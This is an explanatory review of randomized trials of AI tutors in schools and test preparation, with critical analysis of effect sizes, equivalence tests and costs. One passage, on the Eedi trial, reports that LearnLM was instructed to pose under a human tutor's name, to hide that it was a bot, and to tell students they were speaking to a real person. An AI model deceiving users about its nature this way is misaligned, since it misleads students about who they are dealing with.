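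Kestin and Miller think the AI tutor did better because students could work at their own pace and get feedback on their own answers. Miller told the Harvard Gazette that in class, students who know the material get bored while the others struggle to keep up. A human tutor would solve both problems, and written exercises with worked solutions would partly solve them. Nobody in the trial had either, so it is unknown how much the chatbot's conversation contributed.

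The trial lasted only two lessons and had no delayed test, so students may have forgotten the extra physics by the final exam. Some of their enthusiasm may also have come from the tutor's novelty. Kestin doesn't want to replace classes with the tutor. He told KQED that its best use would be to introduce a topic before class, and that it seemed to help with basic homework problems but not advanced ones.

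### One hour with an AI or a human tutor

StudentBench compared AI with one-to-one human tutoring. The company Handshake AI funded and ran it in summer 2026, recruiting participants through Handshake, a job site for students. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, analyzed the results of 2,383 adults, most of them aged 18 to 24, who studied for questions like those on the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Each participant got $50 per session, regardless of their score. A session had four parts:

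1. The student took a test of 27 questions, either quantitative or verbal.
2. The student spent about five minutes reviewing the mistakes.
3. The student spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor, or watching educational videos unrelated to the GRE. The researchers assigned these at random.
4. The student took a second test without help. Its questions were new but matched the first test in topic and difficulty.

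The researchers had two versions of each test and varied which came first, so that an easier second test wouldn't look like learning.

The human tutors taught by video call and had either written GRE questions for a testing company or tutored for the exam for at least five years. Each section had 13 chatbots as AI tutors, ranging from small, cheap models to some of the most expensive available that summer. They taught by text chat, with only basic instructions on how to teach. Both kinds of tutor saw the student's mistakes on the first test and planned the hour around them, but neither saw the second test.

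| | AI tutor vs. videos | Human tutor vs. videos | AI tutor vs. human tutor (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | +6.86 points | +6.27 points | +0.88 (−1.80 to 3.56) |
| Verbal | +5.47 points | +7.52 points | −2.19 (−4.31 to −0.07) |
| Combined | +6.15 points | +7.04 points | −0.58 (−2.18 to 1.03) |

These are differences in how many percentage points students gained between the two tests. The last column isn't exactly the first minus the second, because it also adjusts for which version of the test came first.

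The AI tutors' 6.15-point advantage over the videos equals about 1.7 more correct answers out of 27, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations of students' starting scores. The video group also improved, by 7.8 points, perhaps because these students had reviewed their mistakes and knew what to expect.

The video group didn't study for the GRE during the hour, so some of the 6.15 points may come from practice rather than tutoring. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group working through practice problems alone. The Turkish trial did have such a group, and students who used GPT Tutor did no better on the exam than students with a textbook and notes. Both results could hold if an hour of practice with a chatbot is much better than no practice but not much better than practice with a good book.

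### How an equivalence test works

An ordinary significance test can't show that two tutors are equally good, because a result of "no significant difference" may just mean that the trial had too few students to detect one.

An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is small. It has three steps:

1. Choose the largest difference that would still count as unimportant. Northcutt and colleagues chose a quarter of a standard deviation. The standard deviation of students' gains was about 16.4 points, so the bounds were −4.09 and +4.09 points.
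2. Calculate the range of differences that fits the data. The AI tutors' students gained 0.58 points less than the human tutors' students, with a 90 percent range from −2.18 to 1.03.
3. Check whether the whole range lies inside the bounds. It does, so the test counts AI and human tutoring as equivalent.

The range is a 90 percent confidence interval rather than the usual 95 because the method combines two tests. One checks that AI isn't worse by more than 4.09 points, and the other that it isn't better by more than that. Each test allows a 5 percent risk of error, so the interval leaves out 5 percent at each end.

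The verbal section didn't pass because its range extends down to −4.31, outside the bounds of ±3.89 points. The whole range is below zero, which suggests that human tutors taught verbal questions somewhat better. However, a direct comparison of the two sections did not show that the human advantage was larger in verbal than in quantitative.

Passing an equivalence test means less if the bounds are wide. Human tutors beat the videos by 7.04 points, so an AI tutor could score 4 points below human tutors, losing more than half of that benefit, and still count as equivalent. The combined result is better than this minimum, since even the bottom of its range, 2.18 points below human tutors, would leave AI tutors with about 70 percent of the human benefit.

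### Too few human tutors

That range is less reliable than it looks because StudentBench had 2,139 AI sessions but only 140 human ones, taught by nine tutors in each section. Students who share a tutor form a group, like a class in a cluster-randomized trial, so the margin of error depends on the number of tutors as well as the number of students. Some students took both sections, which linked their tutors' sessions, so the 140 human sessions formed only seven separate clusters, the largest with 102 sessions.

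The combined comparison has 1.59 degrees of freedom, a measure of the independent information behind its margin of error. That is about as many as two or three independent groups would provide. Northcutt and colleagues widened their range to allow for this, but the adjustment is itself unreliable with so little information. Their other figures imply a range of roughly −3.0 to 1.2 if every session were independent. Because sessions shared tutors, the published range should normally be wider than that, but it is narrower.

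The wider range would still pass the test. The result also held when the researchers removed the 86 students who took both sections, which raised the degrees of freedom to 7.4, and when they left out each human tutor in turn. But a simpler analysis that grouped students by tutor, without adjusting for starting scores, didn't establish equivalence in either section.

Two imbalances also raise some doubt about how random the assignment to human tutors was. The human-tutored students started about 5 points below the AI group in both sections, which Northcutt and colleagues attribute to chance. In the verbal section, 57 of the 79 human-tutored students took the two tests in the same order, when about half should have. The analysis adjusts for both imbalances.

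The results suggest that AI tutors did about as well as this small group of experienced tutors on a test taken right after the lesson. Other human tutors might have done better or worse, and nobody tested what students remembered later.

### What the hour cost

The computing for an AI session cost between 7 cents, for Google's small Gemma 4 31B, and $21.24, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Northcutt and colleagues assumed that human tutors cost $75 an hour, based on one test-preparation company's published price. They calculate that each point gained cost $4.81 with a human tutor and about half a cent with Gemma, a ratio of 918 to 1.

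The comparison favors AI because it uses the price a customer pays for a human tutor but only the cost of running a model, leaving out the software, support and profit that a company would charge for. It also counts points that students would have gained without tutoring. Counting only the gain beyond the video group's, a point costs about 1 cent with Gemma and $11 with a human tutor. Adding a company's other charges would not come close to closing the gap either.

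The evidence that Gemma matches human tutors is weaker than the pooled result. Gemma's range of −3.93 to 1.75 points barely fits inside the bounds, and the researchers tested 12 models individually without correcting for the number of tests. They found no detectable difference in gains among the 12 models, even though experts had rated some models' lesson plans much higher than others'. There is no evidence that an expensive model is worth the extra money for this kind of lesson.

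### AI that advises human tutors

AI can also help human tutors teach better. Tutors at FEV Tutor, a company that taught US schoolchildren through text chat, often answered a mistake with little more than "Incorrect" or "Please try again". In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) gave some of these tutors an AI assistant that suggests better replies.

A tutor who wants help clicks a button. The system removes names from the conversation and sends the latest messages and the lesson topic to GPT-4, along with instructions based on how experienced teachers think through a student's mistake. The tutor gets three suggested replies, each using a different strategy, such as giving a hint or asking a simpler question. The tutor can send one, edit it or ignore them all, and the student sees only what the tutor sends.

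The trial ran for about seven weeks in spring 2024 in a southern US school district. The researchers randomly assigned tutors rather than students, and 783 of them taught 1,013 children in grades 3 to 6 who were below grade level in math. The main result is the share of sessions in which the student passed the exit ticket, a short check of the day's topic that students must pass before moving on:

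| Students of | Without Tutor CoPilot | With Tutor CoPilot |
|---|---|---|
| All tutors | 62% | 66% |
| Lower-rated tutors | 56% | 65% |
| Less experienced tutors | 61% | 68% |

The overall gain of 4 points has a margin of error of about 3 points. It is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes the many tutors who rarely clicked the button. Wang and colleagues estimate a gain of 14 points in sessions where the tutor used the assistant because they had access to it, which implies that access led to use in about 30% of sessions.

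The chat records show a plausible reason for the gain. Tutors with the assistant more often asked students to explain their thinking, and they used generic praise less often. They complained that some of the assistant's suggestions were too advanced for the child. Students' ratings of their tutors didn't change.

Better exit-ticket results don't necessarily mean lasting learning. Wang and colleagues had registered a year-end standardized math test as their main outcome, and found no significant effect on it. They focused on exit tickets because the platform gave students whichever tutor was free, so most students had tutors both with and without the assistant, and their year-end scores reflected both.

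The researchers also projected the effect over a full year of 30 sessions. A student would pass 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 more exit tickets, and in earlier data each extra ticket was associated with a test score 0.02 SD higher. The projected gain is 0.024 SD, which is very small, and it assumes that passing a ticket causes the higher score. The assistant costs only about $20 per tutor per year, though. One of the researchers worked part-time for FEV Tutor to build the assistant into the platform.

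### AI drafts that human tutors check

In a trial in five UK secondary schools, human tutors checked messages written by LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching. Google and Eedi, a company with a math practice platform, report the results in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025).

The 165 students, aged 13 to 15, answered multiple-choice questions on the Eedi platform in their normal math lessons. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get a written hint about their likely misunderstanding when they got the first question on a topic wrong. The other 74 instead got a chat with a tutor, who was randomly assigned for each chat to work alone or supervise LearnLM. A supervising tutor could approve, edit or replace each of LearnLM's drafts before the student saw it.

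Tutors sent 76.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters, often a deleted emoji. A review of the edited drafts found five factual errors and nothing harmful. That review could have missed mistakes that tutors approved without noticing.

Tutors most often edited messages to fix the pacing. LearnLM kept asking students to explain answers they had already got right, and tutors stepped in before students lost patience. A typical session had about eight LearnLM messages, so at these rates a tutor would change about two of them. The trial therefore tested an AI tutor with an experienced teacher correcting it.

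| Student answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM | LearnLM vs. human tutor (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | +1.8 points (−1.7 to 5.4) |
| Any later question on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | +0.4 points (−2.5 to 3.3) |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | +5.5 points (−1.4 to 12.4) |

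The last row is the best measure of learning, because a student who retries a question has just had help with it. The difference of 5.5 points is promising, but its range includes zero. The researchers estimate a 93.6 percent probability that supervised LearnLM was better than tutors alone on this measure. Students usually reached the next topic soon after the chat, and the analysis covers only those who reached it the same day.

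Because the same students switched between the two kinds of session, the trial can't show the effect of months of either kind. The switching may also have hidden some of LearnLM's benefit, because several tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from its drafts, and they could use these when they worked alone.

The comparison with written hints is weaker because students could cancel a chat before it began, and the researchers then counted them as having received a hint. If impatient students canceled more often, hints would look worse than they are.

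Students had agreed to take part knowing that their tutors might use AI, but nothing on the screen showed when a tutor was using it. LearnLM was instructed to use a tutor's name and not to reveal that it was a bot. Its instructions also included a reply reminding rude students that they were speaking to a real person. This was partly true, since a tutor was checking the messages. Students might put less effort into their answers if they knew they were talking to an AI.

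Supervision also keeps tutoring expensive. In a small simulation after the trial, in which tutors played the students, a tutor could handle 3.5 chats at once with LearnLM and 2.3 without it. But each chat took longer with LearnLM, so the estimated cost per session fell by only 14 percent, from £1.00 to £0.86. Most of the savings in StudentBench came from having no human tutor.

### Students who were already in the session

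In all four experiments, someone else arranged for the students to be there. Staff supervised the Harvard students over Zoom, StudentBench paid its participants, Tutor CoPilot's students had tutoring at school, and Eedi automatically opened a chat after a wrong answer. The results are good evidence that AI can explain material and respond to mistakes well, at least in math, physics and exam preparation. They are weak evidence of how many students would start a session on their own or come back the next week, which students have to do when a school only gives them a chatbot.

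Some students did very little even when they were paid. Northcutt and colleagues excluded about 8 percent of otherwise eligible AI sessions because the student had sent fewer than three messages or barely tried the practice problems. They did not apply this rule to human sessions, where a tutor on a video call could prompt a silent student. Including the excluded sessions hardly changed the comparison with human tutors, but the share of low-effort sessions could be much larger in a school with no payment and no time limit.

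The Eedi tutors' edits suggest that LearnLM still lacked the skill to keep students interested. One tutor said that students often got frustrated with its questions and "lost complete interest", so the tutor had to override LearnLM, which would have kept asking questions if unsupervised.

A trial could test this by randomly offering students either AI or human tutoring, letting them decide whether to use it, and comparing the intent-to-treat effects. Human tutoring wouldn't necessarily have the larger effect, because many students might never attend, as happened in Toronto. AI tutoring could reach more students because they don't have to book it.

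## Khanmigo in Tennessee middle schools

Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for two school years, from 2024 to 2026, in what they believe is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in public schools. Students in the program learned slightly more math than the comparison students. Khanmigo was always available to them, but they had to start the conversation and ignored it most of the time, so it probably contributed little to the gain.

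### The program and its effect

The students were below grade level in math and already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight. In the grades that the lottery assigned to the program, they spent these sessions on Khan Academy exercises. They could open Khanmigo by clicking a chat icon on the exercise page or one of the suggested questions next to it. The comparison grades kept their usual mix of small-group teaching, worksheets and other software.

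The timetable allowed more than two hours a week, but assemblies, tests and absences used up much of that. Students in the assigned grades practiced for about 30 minutes a week on average, which is roughly what Khan Academy recommends. Total practice before the year-end test rose from 5.7 hours in the first year to 10.8 in the second, and the estimated effect rose too:

| | First year | Second year | Both years |
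|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-to-treat effect | 0.02 SD (±0.07) | 0.084 SD (±0.08) | 0.06 SD (±0.07) |
| Share of terms that assigned students spent in the sessions | 84% | 61% | 72% |
| Implied effect of a full year in the sessions | 0.02 SD | 0.14 SD | 0.09 SD |

The second-year effect is barely statistically significant, and the first-year effect is not significant. The difference between the two years could easily be due to chance. According to its registration, *AI-Powered Tutoring* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024), the trial was designed to detect effects of 0.17 SD or more, so borderline results are unsurprising for an effect half that size.

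The last row divides the intent-to-treat effect by the share of terms that assigned students spent in the sessions. For the second year:

0.084 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.14 SD

The 0.14 SD estimate assumes that students gained nothing from the program after leaving the sessions. If a term after leaving brought half the benefit of a term in the sessions, the effect of a full year would be 0.084 ÷ (0.61 + 0.39 × 0.5) ≈ 0.10 SD. Dividing by 0.61 also widens the margin of error, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 0.28 SD.

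### What students wrote to Khanmigo

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 students' messages to records of about 100,000 exercise sessions. A session ran from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. The median student wrote to Khanmigo in 14 percent of sessions, and in only 17 percent of sessions where they made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful.

| Type of message | Share |
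|---|---|
| Short answer to Khanmigo's question, with no explanation | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested question | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The large share of short answers doesn't necessarily mean students were lazy, since Khanmigo asks a lot of questions and "48" is often a good reply. In sessions with a mistake and at least one message, students typically sent three messages, so they didn't give up immediately once they had started.

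### Practice and tutoring came together

The lottery gave students more Khan Academy practice and access to Khanmigo at the same time. In simplified form, the trial measured the sum of two effects:

total effect = (hours of practice × gain per hour) + (number of chats × gain per chat)

The trial measured the combined effect of Khan Academy and Khanmigo, so it can't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would have required a third group with Khan Academy but no Khanmigo. According to the registration, the team gave Khanmigo to every student in the program to get the most precise estimate of the combined effect. With only 53 grades to divide among groups, a third group would have made every comparison less precise.

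In a separate study of Khan Academy without AI, Eames and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average, and 0.0086 SD in classes that used their practice time most efficiently. At the average rate, 10.8 hours of practice would produce 0.05 SD, leaving about 0.03 SD of the second-year effect that could come from Khanmigo or anything else in the program. At the efficient rate, practice alone would produce 0.09 SD, enough to account for the whole effect. The trial therefore does not clearly show that Khanmigo added anything, but it can't rule out a small contribution.

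Oreopoulos and Low also compared students within the program. Each extra skill mastered per week was associated with a 0.015 SD higher score. Students who chatted more also scored slightly higher, but this link disappeared after adjustment for the number of skills mastered. This is weaker evidence against Khanmigo than it seems, because any benefit from the tutor would come from helping students master skills, and the adjustment removes that benefit. Students also chose how much to chat, and those who chatted most may have been the most confused.

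### Khan's reply and the redesign

Khan defended the 0.14 SD result mainly by arguing that most comparison schools used other practice software. He also pointed out that more than a quarter of the students had a special education designation, and that people often say education software doesn't work for this group.

These are fair points about the program, but they don't strengthen the case for Khanmigo, because the 0.14 SD effect is for the whole program, which was mostly practice.

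Khan accepts that students seldom used the tutor. He blames their reluctance to seek help and a design that required them to ask for it, rather than any limit on what Khanmigo can do. Khan Academy has since rebuilt its classroom software so that Khanmigo takes part in practice automatically, and all its partner districts are due to use the new version in the 2026–27 school year.

The trial ended before the redesign reached the schools, but it included a smaller change of the same kind. On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often or how much students wrote to Khanmigo. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else could have hidden an improvement. Still, the result suggests that the extra click wasn't the main obstacle, and that the redesign will have to do more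 than make the tutor visible to students.

### The 5 percent problem

Low use was a problem for education software long before chatbots. Laurence Holt calls it "the 5 percent problem" because software companies reported good results for students who used a program as recommended, but only about 5 percent of students in each study had used it that much. *The solution for the 'other 95 percent' to learn math* (Horn, 2024) lists the effects on those students for four math programs that Holt examined: 0.26 SD for Khan Academy, 0.20 for DreamBox, 0.22 for i-Ready and 0.14 for IXL.

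In Education Next, Holt compares this to a doctor who prescribes a drug to 100 patients and finds that 95 didn't take it as directed. Even if the 0.26 SD were entirely due to Khan Academy, and students who used it less than recommended gained nothing, the average gain across all students would be only 0.05 × 0.26 = 0.013 SD. The few who use the software enough may also be those who need it least.

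Hamilton County largely solved this problem for practice by making the sessions compulsory and having a teacher present. The average student got close to the recommended 30 minutes as a result. But the problem remained for Khanmigo, because using it during the sessions was still optional.

### Why students don't ask for help

Oreopoulos and Low connect the low use to research on how students make decisions. Asking for help takes effort now for an uncertain benefit later. A single mistake hardly seems worth a conversation, but the missed benefits accumulate when students skip the conversation every time. Students also stick to routines, and struggling students are the least likely to seek help unless prompted.

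Students also find it hard to ask useful questions. A student who adds the denominators of two fractions may not know that this is a mistake. Angel Chung, who developed an AI tutor for high school students in Taiwan, told The Hechinger Report that students "usually don't know what they don't know". According to Oreopoulos and Low, Khan Academy's leaders have said that students struggled to think of questions for Khanmigo.

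Students also got little immediate reward from using Khanmigo, because it asked more questions instead of giving the answer. One student told it to just give the answer, saying the problem was already marked wrong and there was no point in redoing it. The request makes sense if a student only wants to finish the exercise.

The trial didn't test any of these explanations, and some students may have had better options, such as asking a teacher who was working with them in a small group. The records show only that students didn't write to Khanmigo, not whether they avoided help, got it elsewhere, or worked out the mistake alone.

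### Adding a person to encourage students

If students won't start by themselves, an adult or an older student might persuade them. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two school districts with an AI reading tutor for elementary school students. The children were supposed to use the tutor for at least two 30-minute sessions a week, 174 of them in an after-school program in one district and 181 at school in the other.

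A lottery assigned children to use the tutor alone or with a helper. The helpers were after-school staff in the first district and middle school students in the second, and they didn't teach reading. In each session, they spent about ten minutes checking in with a small group, kept the children working on the software for 15 minutes, and finished with a short reflection. The schedule gave these children half as much time on the software as those working alone.

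| | After-school program | During school |
|---|---|---|
| Children working alone who ever used the tutor | 61% | 53% |
| Average weekly use, working alone | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Extra weekly use with a helper | +1.0 minute | +4.4 minutes |
| Extra stories read per week with a helper | +0.20 (71% more) | +0.92 (80% more) |

These percentage increases amount to only about 22 more minutes of use over the whole study in the first district and 98 minutes in the second. The helpers didn't detectably increase the share of children who ever logged on, and reading scores didn't improve in either district.

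This provides almost no evidence about whether the AI tutor can teach reading. Its provider recommends at least 30 minutes a week, and Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* that students never came close enough to that level to find out. Among the children working alone, those who used the tutor tended to be stronger readers and were less likely to receive special education services.

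The researchers don't know why so many children never logged on. Some may have found the software boring, but teachers may also have given them other things to do. In weeks when children did log on, they used the software for about 13 minutes in the after-school program and 26 minutes at school, so much of the lost time came from weeks with no use. A helper can't make up for sessions that don't take place. In Hamilton County, students practiced far more when they had to attend sessions.

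### A tutor that starts after a mistake

Another solution is for the tutor to offer help without waiting for students to ask. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built a math practice program called NUMI and tested it in the same Tennessee district in March 2026, as reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*. The 6,997 students, in grades 6 to 8, used it for one class period of about 50 minutes, watching a short video and then practicing. They took a test about a week later.

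NUMI randomly gave half the students an AI tutor. The other students saw a worked solution when they made a mistake. The AI tutor stepped in after the first mistake, named the likely misunderstanding, and led the student through the solution one question at a time. After later mistakes, it alternated between this guidance and showing the solution. Students could also ask for help getting started and choose between two possible first steps. The tutor never gave the final answer.

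A second lottery decided whether students had to follow a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before moving on. Students without the rule could leave an exercise much sooner. Oreopoulos and colleagues expected the rule to make the AI more useful by giving students more reason to understand their mistakes.

Students did use the tutor. In a single class, those with both AI and the rule averaged 2.3 walkthroughs and two requests for help getting started. About 42 percent typed at least one substantive message about the math.

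Among students with the mastery rule, AI made recovery from mistakes slower but more successful. Without AI, students got the next question right 32 percent of the time after a mistake, and with AI the rate was 8.5 percentage points higher. Students with AI needed about one fewer attempt to reach their next correct answer, but took almost three minutes longer. This comparison isn't fully random, because it includes only students who made a mistake, and students with AI made fewer. The extra time also meant that, under the rule, students with AI completed fewer questions in the first exercise, about seven compared with nearly ten for those without it.

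The delayed test had two questions on the topic each student had practiced and two on a topic that only other students had practiced. Among students with the mastery rule, the results for the first exercise were:

| Question on the delayed test | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Practiced topic | 37.0% correct | 40.2% correct |
| Unpracticed topic | 33.9% correct | 34.1% correct |

The 3-point gain on the practiced topic is statistically borderline (p = 0.065). The groups did not differ on the unpracticed topic, which is encouraging because a chance difference in ability would probably have shown up there too. The gain is small, but practice without AI or the rule raised scores on this exercise by only about 4 points.

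Other results make the finding less certain. The AI had no clear effect on the second exercise, which many students didn't reach. Without the mastery rule, students with AI did slightly worse on the practiced topic, though this could be chance. Oreopoulos and colleagues report that the gain came from the harder topics, where a tutor should help most. But students without AI got 44 percent right on the "harder" topics and 30 percent on the "easier" ones, so the labels may be wrong. In FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*, Oreopoulos describes the results as "at least some hints" of a benefit.

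Without AI, the mastery rule raised the share of students who answered three questions in a row correctly on the first exercise from 30 to 58 percent, but had no detectable effect on the test a week later. Some students probably reached three in a row through luck or familiarity with similar questions. Software companies and teachers often treat such a streak as proof of mastery, but here it was a poor guide to what students remembered.

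### A tutor that chooses the next problem

A tutor can also help by choosing better problems, without conversation. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues) tested this in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools in 2025. All students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which held back answers until they had made a serious effort. A lottery assigned students practice problems either in a fixed order, from easy to hard, or in an order that the software adapted to them.

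The adaptive version worked like this:

1. It estimated how well the student could already do the topic, how good the student could become with practice, and how fast the student was learning.
2. After each problem, it updated these estimates. A language model judged how many serious attempts the student had made and how productive the conversation with the chatbot had been. Fixing the spacing in a line of code didn't count as a serious attempt, and asking what a command does counted for more than asking for the answer.
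3. It simulated many possible sequences of easier and harder problems, picked the one with the best predicted result, and gave the student the first problem in it. Then it repeated the process.

Ordinary knowledge tracing estimates what students have learned using only whether their answers are right. In programming, a missing bracket can make a good first attempt fail, so these estimates would show almost no students learning anything.

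On a written exam without devices, students who had received adaptive problems scored 0.15 SD higher, with a margin of error from about 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.22 SD. Students with prior Python skills gained almost nothing, but that estimate is imprecise, so they may have benefited too. Chung and colleagues equate the average gain with six to nine months of schooling, though Chung told The Hechinger Report that this conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

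Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with adaptive problems spent around three minutes longer on each. They also had more productive conversations with the chatbot, as rated by a language model. Chung and colleagues conclude that the adaptive order worked by keeping students engaged. But these students also got harder problems on average, which take longer, so the extra time may partly reflect difficulty rather than engagement. The researchers' main evidence against this explanation comes from a pilot study with only 28 students in the analysis.

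The trial isolates the effect of problem order more cleanly than the Tennessee trial isolates the effect of Khanmigo, but it can't show whether the chatbot helped, because both groups had it. The students were also very different from those in Tennessee. They had volunteered for an optional course with a certificate they could use in college applications, and they had to solve each problem before getting the next. A better choice of problems may do less for students who don't want to practice. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled, leaving out those who dropped out or were flagged for cheating, among others.

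## Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone and other African trials

Khanmigo helped only when students asked, and most of the time they didn't. Three African trials avoided this problem by scheduling AI sessions at set times in the school week, with an adult in the room. In all three, students given the AI learned more than the comparison students. But each trial combined the AI with something else, such as devices, extra study time or a new kind of lesson, and two of the trials lost many students before the final test.

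### A lesson with Gemini

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the largest of the three trials, in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. A lottery within each school and grade assigned about half of the 48 grade 7 and 8 math classes to use Gemini, Google's chatbot. These classes were supposed to use it in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks, or 12 hours in all. The other classes carried on as usual.

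Students could use Gemini only in its Guided Learning mode, which mostly asks questions instead of giving answers. Before a lesson, the teacher set the objectives, wrote prompts for students to type, and prepared question openings for the chalkboard. The lesson then had four steps:

1. The teacher introduced the topic and checked what students already knew.
2. Students worked on it with Gemini in pairs, sharing a tablet or computer. One typed while the other took notes and helped think through the questions, and they swapped roles each lesson. The teacher walked around and helped pairs who were stuck.
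3. The class discussed what it had learned.
4. The teacher summed up the main points.

All the teachers had the same day of training before the lottery, and many taught both kinds of class. Each school also had a field monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems.

Gemini mostly behaved as intended. It asked guiding questions in 76 percent of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2 percent, as classified by another Google model. Ghahramani (2026) of Google DeepMind writes in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* that students were trying to build understanding in 91.4 percent of conversations. That figure gives long conversations more weight, so students who quickly got an answer and stopped barely affect it.

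### How solid the gain is

Students in the Gemini classes finished 0.258 SD ahead, with a margin of error from 0.027 to 0.488. This is an intent-to-treat effect for students who took both the first and the final test, adjusted for their starting scores. Two other estimates appear in the report's appendix:

| Method | Students | Effect in SD (± two standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | 1,637 | 0.22 (±0.27) |
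| Final scores, adjusted for starting scores | 1,423 | 0.26 (±0.23) |
| Change from first to final test | 1,423 | 0.32 (±0.29) |

The first estimate isn't statistically significant. In their revised analysis plan, Ogando Portela, Valdés Aspillaga and Khawar committed to treating the first two estimates together as the main results, but the report's main text gives only the second. That choice is reasonable because the second estimate adjusts for the Gemini classes starting about 0.12 SD behind, and it was the main estimate in the original plan. Gemini lessons probably helped, but the benefit could be anything from trivial to very large.

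The trial was much smaller than planned. Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga registered it with 81 classes and about 4,000 students in *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning on Students’ Mathematics* (2025). In January 2026, after the final tests, they changed the registration to 48 classes and about 2,000 students. Gemini was only for students aged 13 or older, and Google and Fab AI say they left out classes with many younger children if the school had nowhere else to put those children. The numbers fit this explanation, since grade 7 lost 28 of its 44 classes and grade 8 lost only 5 of 37.

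Google's announcement reports 1,763 students, which counts everyone who took at least one test. The AEA RCT Registry lists the 1,423 who took both tests and the 1,637 who took the final one. The report finds a small, statistically significant link between treatment and dropout, though the registry entry says the two were unrelated. Of the students who took the first test, 93 percent of the Gemini group and 91 percent of the comparison group also took the final one.

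In such a case, the original plan, the AEA RCT Registry's *Analysis Plan (AEA Attachment)*, required a calculation of how far dropout could have distorted the effect. The revised plan required this only for gaps above 10 percentage points, and the report doesn't include it. A rough calculation suggests that the distortion is small. Even in the worst case, where the extra students who stayed were all top scorers, removing the top 3 percent of the Gemini group would leave an effect of about 0.2 SD, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

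The whole gain came from grade 8, where the estimated effect is 0.35 SD. In grade 7, Gemini students scored 0.08 SD lower than comparison students. The difference is statistically significant as calculated, but its margin of error is unreliable because there were only 16 grade 7 classes. Google and Fab AI had planned to compare the grades, but they report the result only in the appendix and don't explain it.

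They also estimate that students who completed 12 hours gained 0.38 SD. This is roughly 0.258 divided by 0.69, the share of students who reached 12 hours, so it assumes that a student with 11 hours gained nothing. A second estimate, of 0.016 SD per hour, assumes that every hour helps equally. At that rate, 12 hours would add about 0.2 SD, which is more believable.

### What else could have caused the gain

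Comparison classes had ordinary lessons without devices, so the trial can't separate Gemini's effect from the effects of the tablets and computers, the work in pairs or the four-step lesson. A third group that followed the same four steps with a textbook or ordinary practice software instead of the chatbot could have helped separate them. Google and Fab AI don't claim that Gemini produced the results alone, and they call the teachers' work equally essential.

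Novelty may have helped too. Several teachers said students were excited, and one had seen children "rushing to attend classes". Some students may also have had extra math. Four math lessons a week add up to 24 hours over eight weeks, but some classes logged more than double the requested 12 hours with Gemini, so they must have used it in nearly every math lesson or added sessions.

Other problems would make the measured effect too small. Two teachers said that colleagues from the two groups planned lessons together. One teacher of a comparison class organized extra lessons so that its students would keep up.

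Google led the research and the writing of the report, but an outside consultancy, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and gave the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. Half the questions covered material from the weeks of the trial and half covered broader math. An outside test like this is much better than a developer's own. However, in May 2026 the registry listed neither public data nor the analysis code the researchers had promised to publish, so outsiders couldn't check the calculations.

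Data collection ended on December 10, 2025, five days after the last lessons. Google and Fab AI report no delayed test.

### How 0.258 SD became "1.2 to 1.7 years"

Ghahramani describes the effect as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress, achieved in eight weeks. The method comes from the economists David Evans and Fei Yuan, and amounts to one division:

years of progress = effect in SD ÷ SD that students typically gain in a year of school

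Google's result implies that students in low- and middle-income countries typically gain between 0.15 and 0.21 SD a year:

0.258 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 1.2 years

0.258 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.7 years

The same effect converts to more years of schooling where students normally learn less in a year. Comparison students in the Mindspark trial in Rajasthan gained about 0.31 SD a year, and at that rate the effect equals 0.8 years of schooling. At 0.40 SD a year, the upper limit of Kraft's figures for American students from fifth grade up, it equals 0.6 years.

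The division can go badly wrong when comparison students barely improve. In Sierra Leone, their scores rose by only 0.007 SD during the trial, so dividing by that gain would put the Gemini students' progress at 37 terms.

The conversion also hides the uncertainty, since the full margin of error runs from about 0.1 years to more than 3. Students did somewhat better on a test that was half about recent lessons, but the conversion makes it sound as if they covered an extra year or more of the curriculum. Google and Fab AI also describe the gain more fairly, as enough to move a student in the middle of the group from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

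Ghahramani gives an even larger figure, 1.8 to 2.5 years, for students who completed 12 hours, but this figure is based on the doubtful estimate of 0.38 SD.

### Copilot after school in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested a World Bank program for learning English in nine public schools with computer labs in Benin City, Nigeria. About half of the eligible students, who were around 15 years old, signed up. A lottery gave 657 of them a place and left 671 without one.

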